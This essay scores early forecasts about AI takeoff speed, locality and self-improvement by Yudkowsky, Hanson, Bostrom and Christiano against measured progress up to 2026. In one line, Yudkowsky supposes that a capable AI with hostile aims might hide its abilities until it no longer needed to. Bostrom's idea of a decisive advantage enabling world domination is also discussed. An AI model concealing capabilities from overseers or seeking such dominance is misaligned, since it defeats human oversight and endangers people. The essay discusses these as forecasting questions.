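# Which early AI strategy predictions held up and which failed

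## Who made the early predictions, and how can they be scored?

In early writing on artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, most of it from between 2000 and 2019, a small group of researchers predicted how fast very capable AI would arrive, who would build it, and how governments and the public would respond. The best-known authors are the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Five expectations recur in this writing or in later accounts of it: AI would improve explosively inside a single system, one project would pull far ahead of every other, governments would stay out, the public would not much care, and insight into how intelligence works would matter more than computing power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued at length for explosive improvement and a single leading project. Authors mostly took the expectations about governments and the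 public for granted, and critics put them into words later.

### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers define the threshold differently, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the writer's definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of this discussion, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms and soft in LessWrong's, so judging a prediction of "fast takeoff" requires its author's own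 figures.

In a local takeoff, one system or project leaves the rest of the world behind, unlike industrialisation, which spread across whole economies. The usual reason for expecting one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that makes AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter one, and so on. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

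### The authors and their texts

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In late 2008, he and Hanson, of George Mason University, spent weeks arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event Yudkowsky called "FOOM". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

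On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that AI would probably undergo a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point, where fast meant weeks or hours. He reasoned that human inventors improve their tools but not their own brains. A programmer could ask an AI to write a better version of the algorithm that stores its memories, and the AI could then install the result in itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. He also noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, which suggested to him that natural selection had not met diminishing returns on the way up to human intelligence.

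Most critics disputed the speed of the growth Yudkowsky predicted, but Hanson disputed that it would be concentrated in one project. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding, and it never gained anything close to a dominant position. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required growth of about sixty doublings in roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it reached advanced nanotechnology. In 2011 Hanson granted that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right,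 and that somebody ought to work on that possibility.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in this circle, contributed guest posts on what would happen if software copies of human brains came first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson himself expected AI to start out that way. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher named in that title, became the main advocate of a gradual takeoff in 2018. He predicted a "slow" takeoff, which he defined measurably as world output doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

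Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the blog arguments into a book. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of it, sets out the formula at its centre:

growth rate of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. After the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, or faster if recalcitrance falls. The first project to go through this might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes.

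Katja Grace doubted the link between effort and progress. She led an online reading group on the book and founded AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on such questions. She compared public funding for renewable energy since the 1970s with measures of how the technology improved and found surprisingly little relation. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a different doubt, that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, perhaps the same one that limits human intelligence.

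Researchers turned to governance last. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, published a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, had already asked what policy should aim for if superintelligence were coming, without arguing that it was.

The field was tiny. A reader commenting in 2008 on Yudkowsky's post *What I Think If Not Why* called him one of the few people publicly warning that AI with the wrong goals could be fatal. Before 2014, according to Brundage, the literature on long-term AI risk consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records that Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and two colleagues ran all the administration and organised the research workshops. Muehlhauser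 was also starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's book for some of the workshop participants. In the 2018 revision of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues thanked 37 people by name, including Hanson, Christiano, Grace, Muehlhauser and Shulman. Agreement among people who read each other's drafts is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

They also had very little AI to look at. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over systems such as Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky thought Cyc so hopeless that he would not have feared it even with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon. In the MIRI conversation, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, guessed that somebody, probably Google, might match human visual perception "within 10 or 20 years". Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* points out that Bostrom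 published three years before the 2017 paper behind the design of ChatGPT.

### The five expectations

The written evidence is uneven. The predictions about speed and locality have an author, a date and a number, but the case for insight over hardware has only an author and a date. On 11 December 2008 Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He held that a well-designed mind would need fewer computing operations than a human brain does, that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued nearly the reverse in 1998, that progress in AI keeps pace with researchers' access to faster hardware.

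Yudkowsky described the single leading project most plainly in 2011, borrowing the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". He pictured a programming team much like those of the day, combining some new insights with published ones and working alone until its AI could reprogram itself. Looking back from 2025, Byrnes likewise describes in *Foom & Doom 1* a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. This picture naturally suggests that such a team would also need only a small budget, but that is an inference.

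The record of early predictions about governments and the public is much thinner. Hanson objected in 2008 that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of. His reply assumes that a project could hide, but it does not predict that governments would ignore AI. He came closer to a forecast in the MIRI conversation, where he told Open Philanthropy that civilization "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own" and that he did not particularly expect that to change. Friendliness was his word for AI having goals that are safe for people. He would therefore still be right if states spent billions on AI and voters worried about it daily, as long as neither did anything useful about friendliness.

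Other authors expected more government involvement. Bostrom predicted that intelligence agencies would take an interest in laboratories working on superintelligence, according to Quillette, and by 2018 he and his colleagues noted that several governments had issued reports and national strategies on AI. As for the public, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, whom Yudkowsky put among the field's sillier figures, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) a worldwide political conflict over whether to build superintelligent machines.

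| Expectation | Earliest clear statement | Dissenter of the time | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, local takeoff | Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008: a jump within weeks or hours | Hanson, 2008, on locality; Christiano, 2018, on speed | Argued |
| Single leading project | Yudkowsky, 2011: one team in a basement; Bostrom made the full case in 2014 | Hanson, 2008 and 2014 | Argued |
| Uninvolved governments | No direct statement; closest is Yudkowsky in the MIRI conversation, published 2014 | Bostrom, 2014 | Assumed; critics named it later |
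| Unconcerned public | No direct statement; closest is the same remark | De Garis, 2005 | Assumed; critics named it later |
| Insight outweighs compute | Yudkowsky, 11 December 2008: fewer operations, deep insights | Moravec, 1998 | Argued for insight; small budgets assumed |

### Rules for scoring

Fair scoring starts from the dated text of a prediction, because paraphrase tends to narrow a claim. Brundage complained in 2015 that the press often misread Bostrom, with columnists pointing to the weakness of existing AI as if he had said that superintelligence was close. More careful critics also narrow his claims. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treats his case for a decisive advantage as depending on a takeoff of days or even hours. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, which could mean anything up to several years, and he wrote that a slow one could not be excluded.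 Where no dated text exists, as with the assumption of public indifference, events can count against a widely shared view but not against a particular author.

A conditional prediction should be scored together with its condition, because "If A happens, B will follow" fails only when A happens and B does not. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made their argument for an intelligence explosion easier to check by listing what it did not assume. For instance, it did not assume that early AIs would be geographically local, so the discovery that AI runs in data centres on several continents would not weaken it.

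A prediction also earns credit only where a rival view pointed elsewhere. Both sides in 2008 expected AI to improve, so its improvement favours neither. In terms of probability, an event E shifts the odds between views A and B like this:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

If both views made E equally likely, the fraction is 1 and E favors neither. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) similarly asked each side to write down how much further improvement a given investment in intelligence produces, and which assumptions past observations had already ruled out. In surveys cited by Bostrom and colleagues, machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Their view, like Hanson's, is a rival to the prediction that this step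 would take weeks.

Four verdicts then cover the cases:

- Held up: the condition occurred, and events matched the prediction where a rival view pointed elsewhere.
- Partly held up: part of the claim matched events, or the direction was right and the size or timing was wrong.
- Failed: the condition occurred, and events went against the prediction.
- Not yet tested: the condition has not occurred.

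The claim that takeoff takes weeks once AI reaches human level should be scored "not yet tested" while AI remains below that level. Years of steady progress before that point do not refute it, because the claim only covers what happens afterward. A reader replying to Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* recognized this at the time, noting that if takeoff waits until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, there might be years or decades of warning first.

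The steady progress is still weak evidence. If Hanson's view made it 90% likely and Yudkowsky's made it 60% likely, to use invented numbers, it would shift the odds in Hanson's favour by a factor of only 1.5. Even that factor may be too high, because another commenter on *What I Think If Not Why* argued that a two-year takeoff on a steepening curve would look unimpressive for most of that time.

Yudkowsky's own wording makes his prediction easier to disprove than the slogan does. In his list of 11 December, as Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it, a mind able to write its own textbooks of AI theory is only the upper bound on the ability needed to start the intelligence explosion. He thought the explosion would probably start considerably earlier. Every AI that does useful research on AI without setting off an explosion therefore rules out some of the lower part of his range, though not the top.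 He also wrote in the list that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument. So if superintelligence follows human-level AI by eighteen months, his prediction of "weeks or hours" will have failed without refuting the case he built on it ten days later.

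## Has AI advanced suddenly, or step by step?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both predicted an abrupt rise in AI capability, but they measured it from different starting points. Yudkowsky's jump would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and could come before machines matched people. Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine equals an ordinary adult with the usual reference works and technology. It ends at strong superintelligence, which he placed far above the combined intellect of humanity. He fixed the human baseline at its 2014 level, so later gains in human ability would not change the starting point.

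His three classes of takeoff differ mainly in what people could do during them. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. In a moderate takeoff, people would have time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, only preparations already in place would matter, and the contest might be over before anyone noticed it.

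Bostrom gave none of these classes a percentage in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, though he thought a slow takeoff improbable. He admitted that nothing in history had moved so quickly, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He relied instead on an argument about how a system improves itself.

### Bostrom's formula, worked through

With I for intelligence, O for optimization power (effort), R for recalcitrance (difficulty) and t for time, Bostrom's formula reads:

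dI/dt = O / R

The left side of the equation is the rate at which intelligence increases. Bostrom granted that the equation stays qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its quantities, but it still helps show which assumptions lead to an intelligence explosion.

Suppose first that the difficulty never changes, so R is a fixed number k. Suppose also that the AI has passed the crossover and supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, so O = I. Then

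dI/dt = I / k, which gives I = A × e^(t/k)

where A is the level at the start. Intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 × k. The speed depends entirely on k. If k is ten years, a doubling takes about seven years, and if k is one day, it takes less than 17 hours. Exponential growth is therefore no argument for a fast takeoff by itself.

Now suppose that improvement gets easier as the system improves. Bostrom assumed that people outside the system supply a constant effort c, and that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing hardware and software together. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if difficulty falls in inverse proportion to capability, so R = 1/I. Once the AI adds its own effort, the equation becomes

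dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined, so I = c. Bostrom worked out the first doubling after that point and the thousandfold gain. The other rows below follow from the same equation.

| Capability, as a multiple of its level at the crossover | Months after the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | just under 18 |
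| no upper limit | 18 |

Capability would only have doubled in those 18 months without the AI's own effort. That effort makes each doubling take between half and two-thirds as long as the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so capability would become infinite at a definite date, though Bostrom noted that a real system would reach physical limits first. Even this runaway case takes a year and a half, which is a moderate takeoff by his own definition.

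Difficulty can also rise. If it grows in proportion to intelligence (R = I), then dI/dt = 1, and an AI that does all the work of improving itself still improves only at a constant rate. Predicting the speed of a takeoff therefore requires knowing how quickly the remaining problems get harder, as well as whether AI can improve itself.

### Why difficulty might fall, and why critics doubted it

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect AI progress to become easier around human level. One missing insight might hold AI back for years, and once programmers found it, AI would pass human ability at once. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read far faster could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Developers could give a program that ran on a personal computer thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. Bostrom also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that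 the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of possible minds, so AI might go from one level to the other in about a month.

In *Superintelligence 6*, a post for her reading group, Katja Grace broke Bostrom's argument in the chapter into ten steps and wrote that she did not think the argument held. The step she considered most controversial was that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or bring the crossover close.

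Grace used the example of Google to show how weak the feedback can be. If Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. A 10% improvement would make the staff nearly 10% more productive only if they relied on Google's products for almost everything they did.

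A comment under the post challenged the library example, asking why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Language models have since developed this way, with developers training them on internet text while they were still far below human level. The commenter made the same point about cheap hardware, arguing that a project would already be using it if it helped. Bostrom himself had allowed for this possibility. He wrote that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply, and he gave this as a reason for not ruling out a slow takeoff.

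AI could still advance suddenly if a system is nearly useless below some threshold and works above it. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a software copy of a human brain, for example, would do nothing useful until it was almost perfect, and would then work as well as a person. Hanson said that if computers were already cheap when the first copy worked, its makers could run a great many at once, though he thought this relatively unlikely.

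Yudkowsky believed that intelligence has a threshold below which partial progress achieves little. He compared it to a telephone number, where dialing 90% of the digits correctly does not connect the call. Hanson replied that the human mind contains millions of algorithms, and that computers slowly acquire more of them. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance largely because they disagreed about how useful partial intelligence is.

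### Christiano's test

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argued that AI would advance step by step, because before anyone can build a powerful system, someone can probably build a slightly worse one that is still valuable. Christiano therefore expected the world economy to accelerate visibly before it became unrecognisable. His test for gradual progress was whether world output would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

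World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Although Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about one chance in three.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff overlaps with Bostrom's "moderate" one. For example, AI might go from human level to superintelligence in three years, after a boom in which weaker systems had already doubled world output. Christiano's bet on gradual change and Bostrom's forecast of a fast or moderate takeoff would then both have been correct.

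Yudkowsky objected that world output is a poor measure of AI progress. He argued that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for longer than AI took to advance from driving cars to something far more dangerous. A capable AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to.

Steady progress can look sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports the rise from 5 to 15 as an improvement on some benchmark, but the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of progress is the same.

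Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was human evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first brought little that an outsider would notice, while the second brought mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so apes could have unused potential that a small change would release. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, look for every improvement that makes a product more useful and would not leave a large one unused for long. Yudkowsky accepted that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim directly at general ability, but he did not think anyone could infer from this that AI would be nearly as useful shortly before the threshold as after it.

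Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind running a million times as fast as ours would complete a year of thought in 31 seconds. He asked why computing hardware should still take eighteen months to double once such minds were designing it. Christiano replied that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will exist before AI which is great at it. His reply implies that AI should first become a moderately useful AI researcher, which people can check well before superintelligence.

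### The dispute over Go

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued in an online chat about whether AlphaGo had been a sudden jump in AI. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Yudkowsky thought such a leap should have surprised Christiano.

Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend in Go programs, which had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is a unit of playing strength based on the handicaps given to weaker players. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years before, so it was close to the trend. Its successors gained about eight more stones.

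He first estimated that this was about five years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, which are based on players' wins and losses. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year. At that rate, the gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that exaggerate the gap at the top, he settled on about ten years ahead, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

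Yudkowsky distrusted the stone scale, because someone looking back can choose the measure that makes events look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The episode still counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because the jump turned out to be larger when they measured it more carefully.

Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go programs before DeepMind. He argued that a field with few researchers leaves large gains for the first serious effort, while in a large industry thousands of people compete for every gain. He expected big jumps to become rarer as AI attracted more money. Yudkowsky thought AGI would resemble the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the atomic bomb, inventions that did something no earlier version could do at all. Christiano thought the aeroplane had needed years of improvement before it mattered, and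 that a jump like the bomb was the most extreme case that was plausible.

Grace's project AI Impacts had searched for such cases more systematically. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. They included the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. Large jumps do happen, but some have little effect beyond setting a record.

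### Measured progress since 2019

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a sixtyfold rise in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

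The doubling time has also become shorter. In METR's January table, it was about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic later estimated it at about four months. This speedup fits Bostrom's prediction that effort would rise, because companies were spending far more on AI in these years. It does not show that the difficulty was falling, which his runaway case also requires.

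METR's tests can no longer show whether progress among the strongest systems of 2026 is steady or sudden. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a modelling error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, covers that range. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, gives these scores for the leading models of their time:

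| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a nearly steady rate. In Epoch's figures, it rose about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year.

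That is one change of pace in more than three years, which is nothing like a jump within weeks. But Yudkowsky's objection about hidden scales still applies. Equal gains in points need not mean equal changes in what a system can do in the world, and the imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year would also produce a straight line on a suitable index.

Expectations changed more abruptly than the scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, describes two large surveys of AI experts. The median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. So some of the impression that AI advanced suddenly comes from forecasters who had expected slower progress.

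### AI at work on AI

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has already helped improve AI. Researchers used it in 2016 to find better methods of training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the basic operation in such networks. By 2026 it was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. This is the intermediate stage Christiano predicted.

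Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners should revise any assumption of long timelines if AI automates more than half of that research. Outsiders can hardly measure this, so the best figures come from AI companies themselves.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings.

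A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is abrupt by any standard, but a share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI completes a share s of them instantly while the rest take as long as before. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

At 26%, research is only 1.35 times as fast. The factor is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. In this simplified picture, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. The current figures therefore fit both accounts. AI has gradually become useful for research, as Christiano expected, and research might still speed up sharply when the last human tasks disappear, which is close to Yudkowsky's threshold.

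Published studies give some evidence of how much AI research people still need to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that engineering has become easier to automate than scientific judgement.

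In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

The Epoch index follows a nearly straight line, with no sign yet that this work has sped up progress as a whole. But this is a weak test, because research that Claude led in August 2026 could hardly have affected models released in September. Any acceleration would show up in the scores only later.

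### What Yudkowsky revised

In discussions published in 2021, Yudkowsky compared events with the position he had defended against Hanson. He wrote that reality had landed "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He meant that systems with general abilities needed even simpler designs than he had thought, and that they improved quickly when developers simply gave them more computing power.

He also acknowledged a surprise that counted against him. He had told Hanson that fast gains would require self-improvement, but capabilities had grown a great deal without it. He now thought AI could advance quickly well before any explosion began, and that the world might spend some time with AI that was impressive but not superintelligent. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it makes his forecast harder to refute, because a long stretch of gradual progress no longer counts against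 it.

He still believed in a threshold. In the chat with Christiano and colleagues, he said that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that is almost worthless because it handles only 99% of road situations. He did not expect AI to affect world output much until AGI could bypass the ordinary economy altogether, because world output combines so many industries, each with its own bottlenecks.

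The car analogy has held up poorly, because language models are still incomplete and Anthropic nevertheless relies on one for most of its code. His expectation about world output has held up better. Output has grown far more slowly than 19% a year, although AI has advanced from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours.

### Two separate scores

The prediction that AI would advance suddenly on the way to human level has failed so far. Systems became useful long before they were complete, and they improved over years through many releases. The large gains did not require self-improvement. Hanson and Christiano expected this pattern, so it favours their view over Yudkowsky's. Go, a field that few people had worked on, is an exception. The steady progress was also much faster than many experts had expected, which fits Yudkowsky's general sense of urgency better than those experts' caution.

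Predictions about what follows human-level AI are rated "not yet tested". Bostrom's 2014 forecast of a fast or moderate takeoff starts from human-level AI, and agents that need human help with half of their longer tasks have not reached that level. There is somewhat more evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, because systems that write most of a leading company's code have not set off the intelligence explosion he expected. It might still start when AI can also choose the research questions and judge the results.

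Christiano's test also remains open, but it has become harder to pass as time has gone by. If world output keeps growing at about 3% a year until the year in which it doubles, he will have been wrong, however smoothly benchmark scores rose beforehand. For him to be right, growth must speed up sharply before that year, and the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time there is for that to happen.

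## Did improvement happen inside one system, or across a whole industry?

AI could improve very quickly without the gains staying inside one project. Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds might double every week to month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about who would share in that growth, and by 7 December 2008 Hanson had concluded that this question of locality was "the real sticking point" between them. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

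### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay put

In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and sells almost nothing until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead of the rest. The gap grows when early wins help produce later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors build to shared standards, or when they need inputs from one another.

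Yudkowsky accepted the list and thought the gap would also grow if competitors used very different designs, or if each one's output quickly became an input to its next improvement. They largely agreed on what would make growth local, but disagreed about which of these conditions AI would meet.

In his main argument, on 3 December, Yudkowsky said that someone writing a chess program at the time could get a database of past games, but nobody sold ready-made knowledge that would work in any AI, because every research group built its system differently. He thought even two AIs running the same source code would have trouble sharing what they learned. If each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

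Yudkowsky reasoned the same way about improvements to the program itself. An AI that finds a better algorithm can install it in its own code at once, but an AI with a different design can use it only after someone adapts it. He thought AIs able to adapt algorithms for each other would already understand AI theory well enough to start an intelligence explosion. The explosion would therefore probably begin before AIs could trade improvements, and the gains would compound inside the system that made them.

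He allowed that developers might deliberately build a family of AIs that could exchange knowledge, and he doubted that translation problems would hold superintelligences back for long. His claim that improvements would not spread was also conditional on rival projects still having incompatible designs when takeoff began.

### Why Hanson expected them to spread

Hanson replied three days later that a new technology usually appears in many styles, then settles on a popular one as people use it and learn what works. For example, inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail. Hanson expected AI to converge in the same way, which would make improvements easy to copy.

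His argument also depended on a distinction between architecture and content. By architecture he meant the most important and least modular features of a system, and by content the many small parts that developers can add one at a time. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards, the whole industry can grow quickly without any project leaving the others behind. A runaway project would need a series of powerful architectural insights, each strong enough to help the system find the next. Hanson worked out what twenty such insights would achieve if each doubled the system's effectiveness:

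2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

He thought that a millionfold gain would still be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

In their live debate in 2011, Hanson compared a mind to New York City. He argued that a planner could build a city in the desert with better roads and pipes, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from its people and the many specific things they do. Yudkowsky answered with chimpanzees, whose brains have almost the same areas as ours. Chimpanzees know things we do not, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they are not better than us at any science. He guessed that AI was still missing about ten deep insights, but later in the debate said that one or two might be enough.

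Yudkowsky then separated two questions that the "brain in a box in a basement" had combined: whether anyone could build a mind that learned a million times faster than people do, and whether a single team would have it to itself. He pointed out that computers already ran at about two billion cycles a second and neurons at about two hundred. Hanson replied that this could not put one team ahead of another, since others had fast computers too.

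Yudkowsky was alarmed even by the possibility that improvement would spread across many AIs. In 2008, he considered what would happen if AIs traded improvements freely, and he concluded that people would still be left out, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. He told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not outrun each other than to argue that they would not collectively outrun humanity.

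### Scoring the debate in 2023

In 2023, a pseudonymous blogger reread the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had come true. The blogger used only the 2013 book, which has more than 700 pages, to avoid picking out the best or worst things either man had ever said. Because both men wrote parts of the book, each one's record could also be compared with the other's. The blogger considered only predictions for which there was now strong evidence, and asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Hanson or to someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

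| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Blogger's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will learned content pass easily between AIs? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improved algorithms pass easily between AIs? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | No, mostly on algorithms | Yes | Hanson |
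| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Mostly not | Yes | Disputed |
| Can a simple design generalise widely? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Disputed |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Disputed |

Cyc was the clearest win for Yudkowsky. He had proposed replacing all the English words in an AI's database with random symbols and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess computer would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would know almost nothing about the real world. Hanson had expected that if knowing many facts was as important as Cyc's creator believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. By 2011, he had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind. Yudkowsky gained less from the emulation question, because both men had said they were very unsure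 about dates.

The blogger pointed out that most AI developers had adopted neural networks, and largely one design, the transformer. They routinely reused parts of one trained network in another, and had adapted language models to handle images without great difficulty. They could also average the weights of two image generators fine-tuned from the same original and get a working mixture. However, people did all of this sharing, not the AIs themselves.

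Both sides had some evidence about whether AI needs human knowledge. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. Hanson called it very weak evidence because he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. The blogger countered that GPT-4 and similar models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. The blogger also said that programs for the video game StarCraft II needed human examples, and wrongly said the same of Dota 2. OpenAI's Dota 2 program started from random play and learned by playing against itself, although people designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices.

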